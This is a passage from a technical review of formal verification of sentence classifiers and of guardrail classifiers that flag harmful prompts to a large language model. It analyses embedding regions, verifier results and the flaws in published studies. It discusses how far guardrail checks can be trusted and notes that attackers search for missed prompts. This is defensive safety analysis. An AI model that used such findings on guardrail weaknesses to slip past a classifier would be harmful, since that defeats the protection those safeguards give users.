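With the two S-GPT encoders, the fractions on the robot data rose from about 0.3% to between 11% and 12%. On the medical data, they rose from 11.02% to 20.19% with the smaller encoder and from 13.44% to 24.92% with the larger one.

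### The cost in accuracy and false alarms

Training in word-level boxes reduced test accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on the robot data, and training in Polyjuice boxes reduced it by 1.0 point on the medical data. Training in character-level boxes or cubes slightly increased accuracy on the medical data.

Accuracy combines two kinds of error, so it doesn't show a shift from one to the other. For the 17-point boxes, Casadio and colleagues also report precision, the share of flagged sentences that are positive, and recall, the share of positive sentences that the head flags. (A footnote in their paper swaps the two formulas, but the reported accuracy matches the usual definitions.) With Sentence-BERT, training on the unfiltered robot boxes raised recall from 91.29% to 98.63% and lowered precision from 95.68% to 84.97%. Because the robot classes are equal in size, this means the share of harmless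 sentences flagged rose from about 4% to about 17%. On the medical data, that share rose only from about 4% to about 6.5%.

The result was more extreme with the larger S-GPT encoder. After training, recall on the robot data was 99.80% but precision was 60.18%, so the head flagged about two thirds of the harmless sentences. A head that flags everything would have a precision of 50%, yet a verifier could still prove every positive region for it. The verified fraction should therefore be reported with the false-alarm rate, because training only on positive regions rewards a head for flagging too many sentences.

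### Is it the shape or the size?

Casadio and colleagues infer from the baseline results that a region's precision, meaning how closely it follows the paraphrases, matters as well as its volume. Their main evidence is that the boxes and the cubes of half-width 0.05 have similar average volumes but very different verified fractions.

A few large boxes can dominate an average volume, so two sets of boxes with similar averages can still differ in typical size. The average volume of the medical character-level boxes corresponds to a side of 0.099. If their equivalent sides follow a log-normal distribution with a spread of about 20%, the median box has a side of only 0.054.

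ERAN proved 97.86% of the medical cubes of half-width 0.005 and 5.00% of those of half-width 0.05. A straight line between these results gives about 52% for cubes the size of the median box, more than the 39.71% that ERAN proved for the boxes. The spread in size is unpublished, and it could produce the whole advantage. This estimate is very rough, because the same calculation predicts 44% for the robot word-level boxes, and ERAN proved only 1.80% of those.

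Average volume also does not predict which boxes are easiest to verify. On the robot data, the word-level boxes have the second-largest average volume of the seven kinds, but Marabou verified a higher fraction of them than of any other kind. The Polyjuice boxes have about 260 times the average volume of the medical character-level boxes, yet ERAN verified more of the Polyjuice boxes. This fits the authors' view that shape matters, but it would also happen if most Polyjuice boxes were small and a few were very large.

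Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping each box's centre but shuffling its 30 widths among the coordinates. The volume would stay the same, but the box would no longer be wide in the directions in which rewording moves the embedding. If the verified fraction fell, that would show that the directions matter. The shuffled boxes would no longer contain all the paraphrases, but the cubes do not contain all of them either.

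These experiments include no balls or hulls, but the box results limit how much hulls could improve on boxes. Since each hull lies inside the corresponding box, at least 45.12% of the robot hulls must be free of counterexamples after training in word-level boxes. Using hulls could add at most the remaining 54.88%, and it adds nothing where the head mislabels one of the sentences. The box results don't guarantee anything about the smallest ball, because it can extend beyond the box.

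### Boxes and zonotopes with the same verifier

Casadio and colleagues made one comparison of shapes using the same verifier. They used CORA to verify the medical head, which had been trained in Polyjuice boxes, on both rotated boxes and zonotopes. They also ran three other verifiers on the rotated boxes.

| Verifier | Region | Verified | Regions proved, out of 811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Rotated boxes | 88.41% | 717 |
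| Marabou | Rotated boxes | 82.24% | 667 |
| ERAN | Rotated boxes | 57.36% | about 465 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% | 452 |
| CORA | Rotated boxes | 29.10% | 236 |

The last column is a reconstruction that assumes 811 Polyjuice boxes, the number inferred from the published volumes. The percentages for α,β-CROWN, Marabou and CORA all correspond to whole numbers of boxes out of 811 but not out of the stated 989.

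Zonotopes nearly doubled the fraction of regions that CORA verified, adding 27 percentage points, but replacing CORA with ERAN on the same boxes added 28. The cause of the gain from zonotopes is also unclear, because Casadio and colleagues do not say how they fitted the zonotopes, how large these were, or how many new sentences they contained. A zonotope fitted to one sentence's six embeddings could be nearly flat, like the parallelotopes described earlier, and would then be easy to verify but contain almost no new paraphrases.

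CORA's failures on the boxes came mostly from loose bounds. α,β-CROWN proved 717 boxes and CORA 236, so at least 481 of CORA's 575 failures were on boxes that contain no counterexample. A narrower region reduces this looseness because fewer ReLUs are undecided. Casadio and colleagues conjecture that zonotopes would also help complete verifiers. Any gain for α,β-CROWN would have to be smaller than CORA's, because α,β-CROWN left only 94 boxes unproved. Adding the linear layer described earlier would make it possible to test the conjecture.

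Marabou and α,β-CROWN are both complete, so with enough time they should agree on every box. α,β-CROWN proved 50 more, which suggests that Marabou ran out of time or memory, or had numerical problems, on at least that many. Casadio and colleagues don't report a time limit or any verifier's settings. In the literature review of their 2025 article, they also state that Marabou verified more than α,β-CROWN, which contradicts their results.

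These missing settings also affect the comparison between boxes and cubes. Marabou is the only complete verifier used on the cubes, and cubes could be slower to verify. Some of the difference between 1.79% and 11.69% on the robot data could therefore come from timeouts.

### Results on safeNLP

The annual verification competition began in 2020 but had no language benchmark until 2024, when Casadio and colleagues contributed safeNLP. The safeNLP results are useful here because many verifiers run on the same heads and boxes.

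The tools often differ in whether they solve a given box and how quickly. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that one tool proved query 252 in 9.9 seconds and another in 18.2 seconds, while no other tool returned an answer. Five tools proved query 250, the fastest in 1.4 seconds. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), three tools solved query 319 and four did not. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, about a dozen tools proved query 1046, in 0.09 to 10.9 seconds. Times from different years are not comparable because hardware and startup time can differ.

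The query numbers run past 1,000, so the 418 boxes that α,β-CROWN proved in 2026 are at most about 40% of the benchmark. Many of the others contain real counterexamples. In 2024, at least seven of the thirteen queries numbered 248 to 260 had one. Raising the verified fraction on such boxes requires a different head or a different region, because even a faster verifier cannot prove a box that contains a counterexample.

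### Diagnosing a failed region

A failed proof can mean that the head mislabels a real paraphrase, that the region contains a misclassified vector far from any paraphrase, or that the verifier ran out of time. Casadio and colleagues publish only the share of successes, so readers can't tell how many of the 94 boxes that α,β-CROWN did not verify failed for each reason. The following checks separate the three causes, starting with the check that takes the least effort.

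1. **Run the head on every sentence used to build the region.** If it mislabels one, no shape that contains all the sentences can pass. Someone should then read the sentence. If the rewording has lost its label, like Vicuna's "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", it should be removed and the region rebuilt. If the label still holds, the head has a real weakness and needs more training.
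2. **Search the region with PGD.** This takes far less computation than a proof and often finds a counterexample quickly. If the search finds none, a counterexample may still exist.
3. **Verify the convex hull of the same points with a complete verifier.** If the proof succeeds, the head is correct on every average of the paraphrases, and any counterexample in the original region lies in the extra space that its shape adds.

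The third check is more reliable than looking at where one counterexample lies. PGD changes every coordinate at each step, so in a box it tends to end at or near a corner, even if the head also makes mistakes closer to the sentences. For the score $3-|x-y|$, PGD finds the corner $(4,0)$, which is 2.4 from the nearest point of the hull. The hull passes with a lowest score of 2, so the ordinary box causes the failure and rotating it is enough. But the earlier head with the margin $|x_1-x_2|-0.05$ fails at a point inside the hull, so no convex region that contains those rewordings can pass.

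A counterexample inside the hull may still not correspond to any sentence. Researchers can investigate this by writing rewordings based on its weights, as described earlier. For a counterexample outside the hull, they can compare its distance from the hull with the distances of paraphrases they left out when building the region. If it is much farther away than any of these, a tighter shape would probably exclude it without losing many real sentences.

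After a timeout, the best clue is the gap between the verifier's lower bound on the margin and the lowest margin that PGD found. If the bound is $-0.5$ and PGD found nothing below 1.2, the region probably contains no counterexample and the bound is too loose. More time, a second verifier or splitting the region may then produce a proof. If PGD found a margin of 0.01, the head is barely correct somewhere in the region, and more training is likely to help more than more computation.

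Shrinking the region might help in either case, but it would change what the proof covers. The sentences in a small paraphrase box typically lie on several of its faces, so moving all the limits inwards even slightly would probably exclude most or all of them.

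## Enclosing a cluster or a whole class in one region

A region can surround a cluster of similar sentences or every sentence of a class, instead of one sentence and its perturbations. These larger regions are much more likely to contain new sentences. By the formula for independent coordinates, a box around 3,400 points in 30 dimensions contains a new point from the same source 98% of the time, compared with 0.018% for a box around seven points.

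But a larger region also contains more vectors that the head might mislabel, and it may contain sentences of the wrong class. While developing ANTONIO, Casadio and colleagues found that verifiers fail on boxes drawn naively around data points. They added shrinking and clustering to make these boxes smaller.

### Shrinking

The shrinking algorithm starts with the box around all the positive sentences and goes through the negative sentences one at a time. If a negative sentence lies inside the current box, the program does the following:

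1. In each coordinate, it finds which of the box's two limits is nearer to the negative sentence.
2. It counts how many positive sentences the box would lose if that limit moved just past the negative sentence.
3. It moves the limit with the smallest loss and leaves the others where they are.

Suppose the four points in the earlier example are positive sentences. Their box runs from 0 to 4 in both coordinates, so it also contains a negative sentence at $(3.5,0.5)$. The box can exclude that sentence if the nearer limit in either coordinate moves past it. Moving the first coordinate's limit from 4 to just below 3.5 loses the positive sentence at $(4,3)$, while moving the second coordinate's limit from 0 to just above 0.5 loses the one at $(0,0)$. Either move loses one positive sentence and leaves a box of area about 14.

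The algorithm does not always keep as many positive sentences as possible. It considers moving only the nearer limit in each coordinate, although moving the farther one sometimes loses fewer positive sentences. It also removes negative sentences one by one, so the final box can depend on their order.

A more serious fault is that the limit moves too little. Casadio and colleagues place it only $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$, beyond the negative sentence. After the program removes the last negative sentence, the box still contains a vector $e^{-100}$ away from it. The head's scores change continuously, so if the head labels that sentence correctly, it almost certainly gives the nearby vector the same label, and the proof must fail. If a box needed any shrinking, a verifier can therefore prove it only when the head mislabels the last sentence removed.

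Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic makes this slightly worse. Adding $4\times10^{-44}$ to 0.5 gives exactly 0.5, so the sentence that was meant to be removed usually stays on the face of the box.

Casadio and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in a footnote: perturbations of the removed negative sentence may remain inside the box, and if the head labels them correctly, no proof is possible. They call for cleverer algorithms. A simple improvement would be to pull every limit in to the nearest remaining positive sentence after each move, which loses no further positives. In the example, removing $(0,0)$ would then leave a box from 1 to 4 in both coordinates, with area 9, and the negative sentence would be 0.5 outside it.

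### Clustering

The other method divides the positive sentences into $k$ clusters and draws a box around each. Casadio and colleagues use k-means, which starts with $k$ centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

With $k=2$, the four-point example splits into one cluster containing $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and another containing $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$. Each cluster's box has area 1, and neither box contains the negative sentence. The disadvantage is that the boxes leave a gap between them, so a new paraphrase at $(2,2)$, in the middle of the original box, is now in neither.

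K-means requires $k$ to be set in advance, and different starting centres can give different clusters. It also assigns every sentence to a cluster, so an outlier stretches its cluster's box. Because k-means does not use the negative sentences, a cluster's box may still contain some. Casadio and colleagues therefore shrink the cluster boxes too, which brings back the fault described above.

### Results for class-wide and cluster boxes

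The table shows Casadio and colleagues' results with the verifier ERAN. The side is the side length of a cube with the same volume as the average box. "Trained" is the best result from six heads trained by searching the class-wide box, the cluster boxes or the small cubes for misclassified vectors.

| Region, robot data | Average volume | Side | Verified, baseline | Verified, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
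| One shrunk box | $7.55\times10^{-11}$ | 0.46 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 clusters | $1.02\times10^{-16}$ | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 clusters | $6.23\times10^{-18}$ | 0.27 | 1.33% | 1.33% |
| 200 clusters | $3.31\times10^{-20}$ | 0.22 | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| 250 clusters | $6.42\times10^{-22}$ | 0.20 | 0.41% | 0.41% |
| Cubes of half-width 0.005 | $1.00\times10^{-60}$ | 0.01 | 88.67% | 98.22% |

| Region, medical data | Average volume | Side | Verified, baseline | Verified, trained |
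|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shrunk box | $2.60\times10^{-9}$ | 0.52 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 clusters | $6.56\times10^{-15}$ | 0.34 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 clusters | $3.25\times10^{-17}$ | 0.28 | 0% | 1.08% |
| 200 clusters | $4.67\times10^{-19}$ | 0.24 | 2.10% | 3.60% |
| 250 clusters | $2.42\times10^{-20}$ | 0.22 | 4.08% | 6.00% |
| Cubes of half-width 0.005 | $1.00\times10^{-60}$ | 0.01 | 97.86% | 99.60% |

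Each of the robot percentages for clusters probably represents a single verified box, since 1.33% is one box in 75, 0.52% is one in 192, and 0.41% is one in 244. If so, the sets contained fewer boxes than stated. The best medical result, 6.00%, is 15 boxes out of 250. With 989 titles in 250 clusters, the average cluster has about four titles, and some may have just one, which would make the box a single point.

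Mislabelled positive sentences explain few of the medical failures. The baseline head correctly classifies 93% of the positive medical titles in the test set. If its accuracy is similar on the clustered titles and its errors are independent, it labels every title correctly in about three quarters of the 250 clusters. ERAN proved only 4.08% of the 250. The other failures occurred because the head misclassifies vectors between the titles, including those next to removed negatives, or because ERAN's bounds were too loose. Casadio and colleagues report no Marabou results for these boxes, so it is unclear how much a complete verifier would help.

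Training inside the cluster boxes did little to improve verification. On the robot data, it eliminated the only verified box among the 100 clusters and the only one among the 200. On the medical data, the head that verified the most of the 250 boxes was trained in the 50 larger ones, while the head trained in the 250 boxes verified only 4.40% of them. Training inside the boxes raised test accuracy slightly, to at most 94.45% on the robot data and 95.47% on the medical data, both about one percentage point above the baseline.

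The shrunk box is also less useful than its size suggests, because it contains only 50.91% of the perturbed robot questions and 37.13% of the perturbed medical titles. The predicted coverage for a box around 3,400 points is 98%, which suggests that shrinking removed much of the box's coverage, although part of the gap may arise because perturbed sentences differ from the originals. The study doesn't report coverage for the cluster boxes.

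### The smallest cubes

Cubes of half-width 0.005 are the opposite extreme. ERAN verified up to 99.60% of them, but their coverage is at most 1.95%. An input with a single typing error will usually have an embedding outside all of them.

Training in these cubes also seems to have made the robot head flag more harmless questions. Every proved cube has a correctly labelled centre, so the head with 98.22% of its cubes proved correctly labels at least that share of the positive questions. Its training accuracy is 93.48%, so if the two classes are equal in size and the cubes surround the training questions, it must wrongly flag at least 11% of the negatives. Its test accuracy, 91.59%, was the lowest of the six.

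### Regions around harmful prompts

Kezins and colleagues apply class-wide and cluster regions to guardrail classifiers. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on the guardrail safety data set AEGIS 2.0. They built the regions from 10,000 harmful exchanges in a different data set, Toxigen, which contains machine-generated text for detecting hate speech.

The regions lie in the space of the last hidden state before the classification head. This state is the vector $x$ that the language model computes for one token summarising the whole input, which is the first token in BERT and the last in GPT-2 and Llama. The head computes the score $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, with $z=w\cdot x+b$, and flags the input if the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

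Each classifier has two thresholds, both chosen on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. The optimal threshold best balances catching harmful records with passing harmless ones. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful records. The table gives the results. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful record scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

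| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful exchanges | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Single box, either threshold | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample |
| Cluster boxes, either threshold | counterexample | counterexample | counterexample |
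| Gaussian mixture, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Gaussian mixture, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

### Checking a box by its worst vector

For the first kind of region, Kezins and colleagues draw one rotated box around all the harmful vectors. They use the signs of the weights to find the lowest-scoring vector in the box, $x^{*}$, as described earlier, and compute its score.

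An appendix proves that if the score at $x^{*}$ exceeds $\tau$, so does the score at every other point in the box. The converse holds because $x^{*}$ is in the box, so if its score does not exceed $\tau$, it is a counterexample.

In the four-point example, the result depends on both the shape and the threshold. Let the points be harmful prompts and let $z=2+x-y$. The lowest-scoring prompt is $(3,4)$, with $z=1$ and a score of 0.73. The lowest-scoring vector in the ordinary box is $(0,4)$, with $z=-2$ and a score of 0.12, so the box fails at BERT's optimal threshold of 0.48. The rotated box passes at that threshold because $z$ never falls below 1 inside it. At Llama's threshold of 0.80, no shape around the four points can pass, because the prompt $(3,4)$ fails.

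### Why every box had a counterexample

All three single boxes were certain to fail verification because each contains the 10,000 harmful exchanges used to build it, and some of these score far below both thresholds. Kezins and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that the counterexamples reflect real errors and not just loose boxes. They are right, but this also means that running the classifiers on those exchanges was enough to settle the three queries.

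The GPT-2 box would fail verification even if the classifier made no mistakes, because it contains many harmless prompts. The held-out test described earlier also included 100 harmless records. The box contained 83 of the 100 harmful records, and only 56% of the records inside it were harmful, so it also contained about 65 harmless ones. At its optimal threshold, GPT-2 wrongly flags 25 of the 100 harmless records in its evaluation. If these are the same 100, the box contains at least about 40 harmless records that the classifier labels correctly, and each counts as a counterexample. The region needs correcting as well as the classifier, but the study does not shrink its boxes to exclude harmless records.

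The second kind of region uses several boxes, one for each cluster found by HDBSCAN. This algorithm measures density by the distance from each point to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, links the points into a tree and separates the dense groups. Unlike k-means, it requires a minimum cluster size rather than the number of clusters, and it can leave isolated points unclustered. Kezins and colleagues use cosine distance and set $m$ equal to the minimum cluster size, which is 500 for BERT, 350 for GPT-2 and 25 for Llama in the final verification.

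Clustering brought limited gains. For GPT-2, harmful records rose from 56% to about 65% of the records inside the boxes, but the share of all harmful test records that the boxes contained fell from 83% to about 61%. BERT's cluster boxes contained almost no harmless records, but they contained fewer harmful ones than its single box did. For Llama, the number of harmful test records inside rose from 23 to at most 28, while the number of harmless ones seems to have risen from about 3 to about 16.

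The cluster results are also less informative about the classifiers than a verified fraction would be. Kezins and colleagues give one answer for each set of boxes, so some individual boxes may have passed. HDBSCAN may also have left out the lowest-scoring prompts, in which case the failures came from elsewhere in the boxes.

### Replacing the region with a probability distribution

The third construction is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $K$ bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful vectors. Component $c$ has weight $\pi_c$, mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes its spread in every direction. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, so in component $c$ the value $z$ has mean $m_c=w\cdot\mu_c+b$ and standard deviation $s_c=\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_c w}$. A score exceeds $\tau$ when $z$ exceeds $t=\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, so the probability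 that a random vector from the mixture scores above the threshold is

$$P=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_c-t}{s_c}\right),$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$.

This changes the claim from "the head flags every vector in this region" to "the head flags this share of random vectors from the fitted distribution". The new claim allows the head to miss some vectors, and its accuracy depends on how well the distribution fits the data. It also provides little evidence about attackers, who search for prompts that the head misses instead of drawing prompts at random. BERT's 100% at the pessimistic threshold is rounded, since a Gaussian always leaves some probability below any threshold. One of the 10,000 known harmful exchanges scores 0.070, well below that threshold of 0.13. The lower threshold also makes BERT flag 59 of the 100 harmless evaluation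 records, and GPT-2 flag 83.

BERT's 55% at the optimal threshold may be a poor estimate. In ordinary testing at the same threshold, BERT caught 86 of 100 harmful records, which would be almost impossible if only 55% of such records scored above it. The 100 test records may be easier than the other 10,000, or a single bell curve may fit the scores badly. For example, if most values of $z$ are slightly above the threshold and a minority are far below it, a symmetric curve with the same mean and variance puts too much probability below the threshold. Kezins and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that few of BERT's harmful representations lie safely above the threshold.

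Counting how many of the 10,000 values of $z$ exceed the threshold would help decide between these explanations. BERT's mixture has one component with a full covariance matrix, so projecting it onto $w$ gives the same normal distribution as fitting one directly to those values. The share of values above the threshold estimates the same probability without assuming a normal distribution.

Working with $z$ directly would also avoid an approximation in the Llama result. Estimating a full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates requires far more data than estimating a diagonal one, so Kezins and colleagues use diagonal matrices, which ignore correlations between coordinates. The estimated variance of $z$ can then be too small or too large, so the 80% may be too high or too low.

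### Cheap to check but not easier to pass

With a one-unit head, checking a box takes one pass over the coordinates. For Llama, the weights are rotated first, which takes about 17 million multiplications and is still very fast. But however simple the head is, in thousands of dimensions a box around many prompts extends far beyond all of them.

The table below illustrates this for a head with random weights and 10,000 prompts whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. It shows how far the lowest value of $z$ in each region lies below the prompts' average $z$, in standard deviations of $z$. The ellipsoid contains 95% of the prompts.

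| Region | 768 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Ellipsoid | 29 | 65 |
| Box | 85 | 197 |

If the average prompt is 10 standard deviations above the threshold, the classifier flags every prompt and the hull passes verification, but the ellipsoid and the box fail by a wide margin. Trained weights are not random, so the real distances may be much shorter. If the weight vector lies along one axis of the box, the box extends only as far as the hull in that direction.

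Verification also reveals little about a one-unit head, because the head flags exactly the vectors on one side of the hyperplane $w\cdot x+b=\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, which is known from its weights. A proof over a box does not show where new harmful prompts will fall, which remains unknown.

Deeper heads are harder to check. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a guardrail that applies a six-layer network to the final hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and separates harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.981, so the hidden states carry the relevant information. But with six layers, the signs of the weights no longer determine the worst vector in a box, and checking even a small region requires bound propagation.
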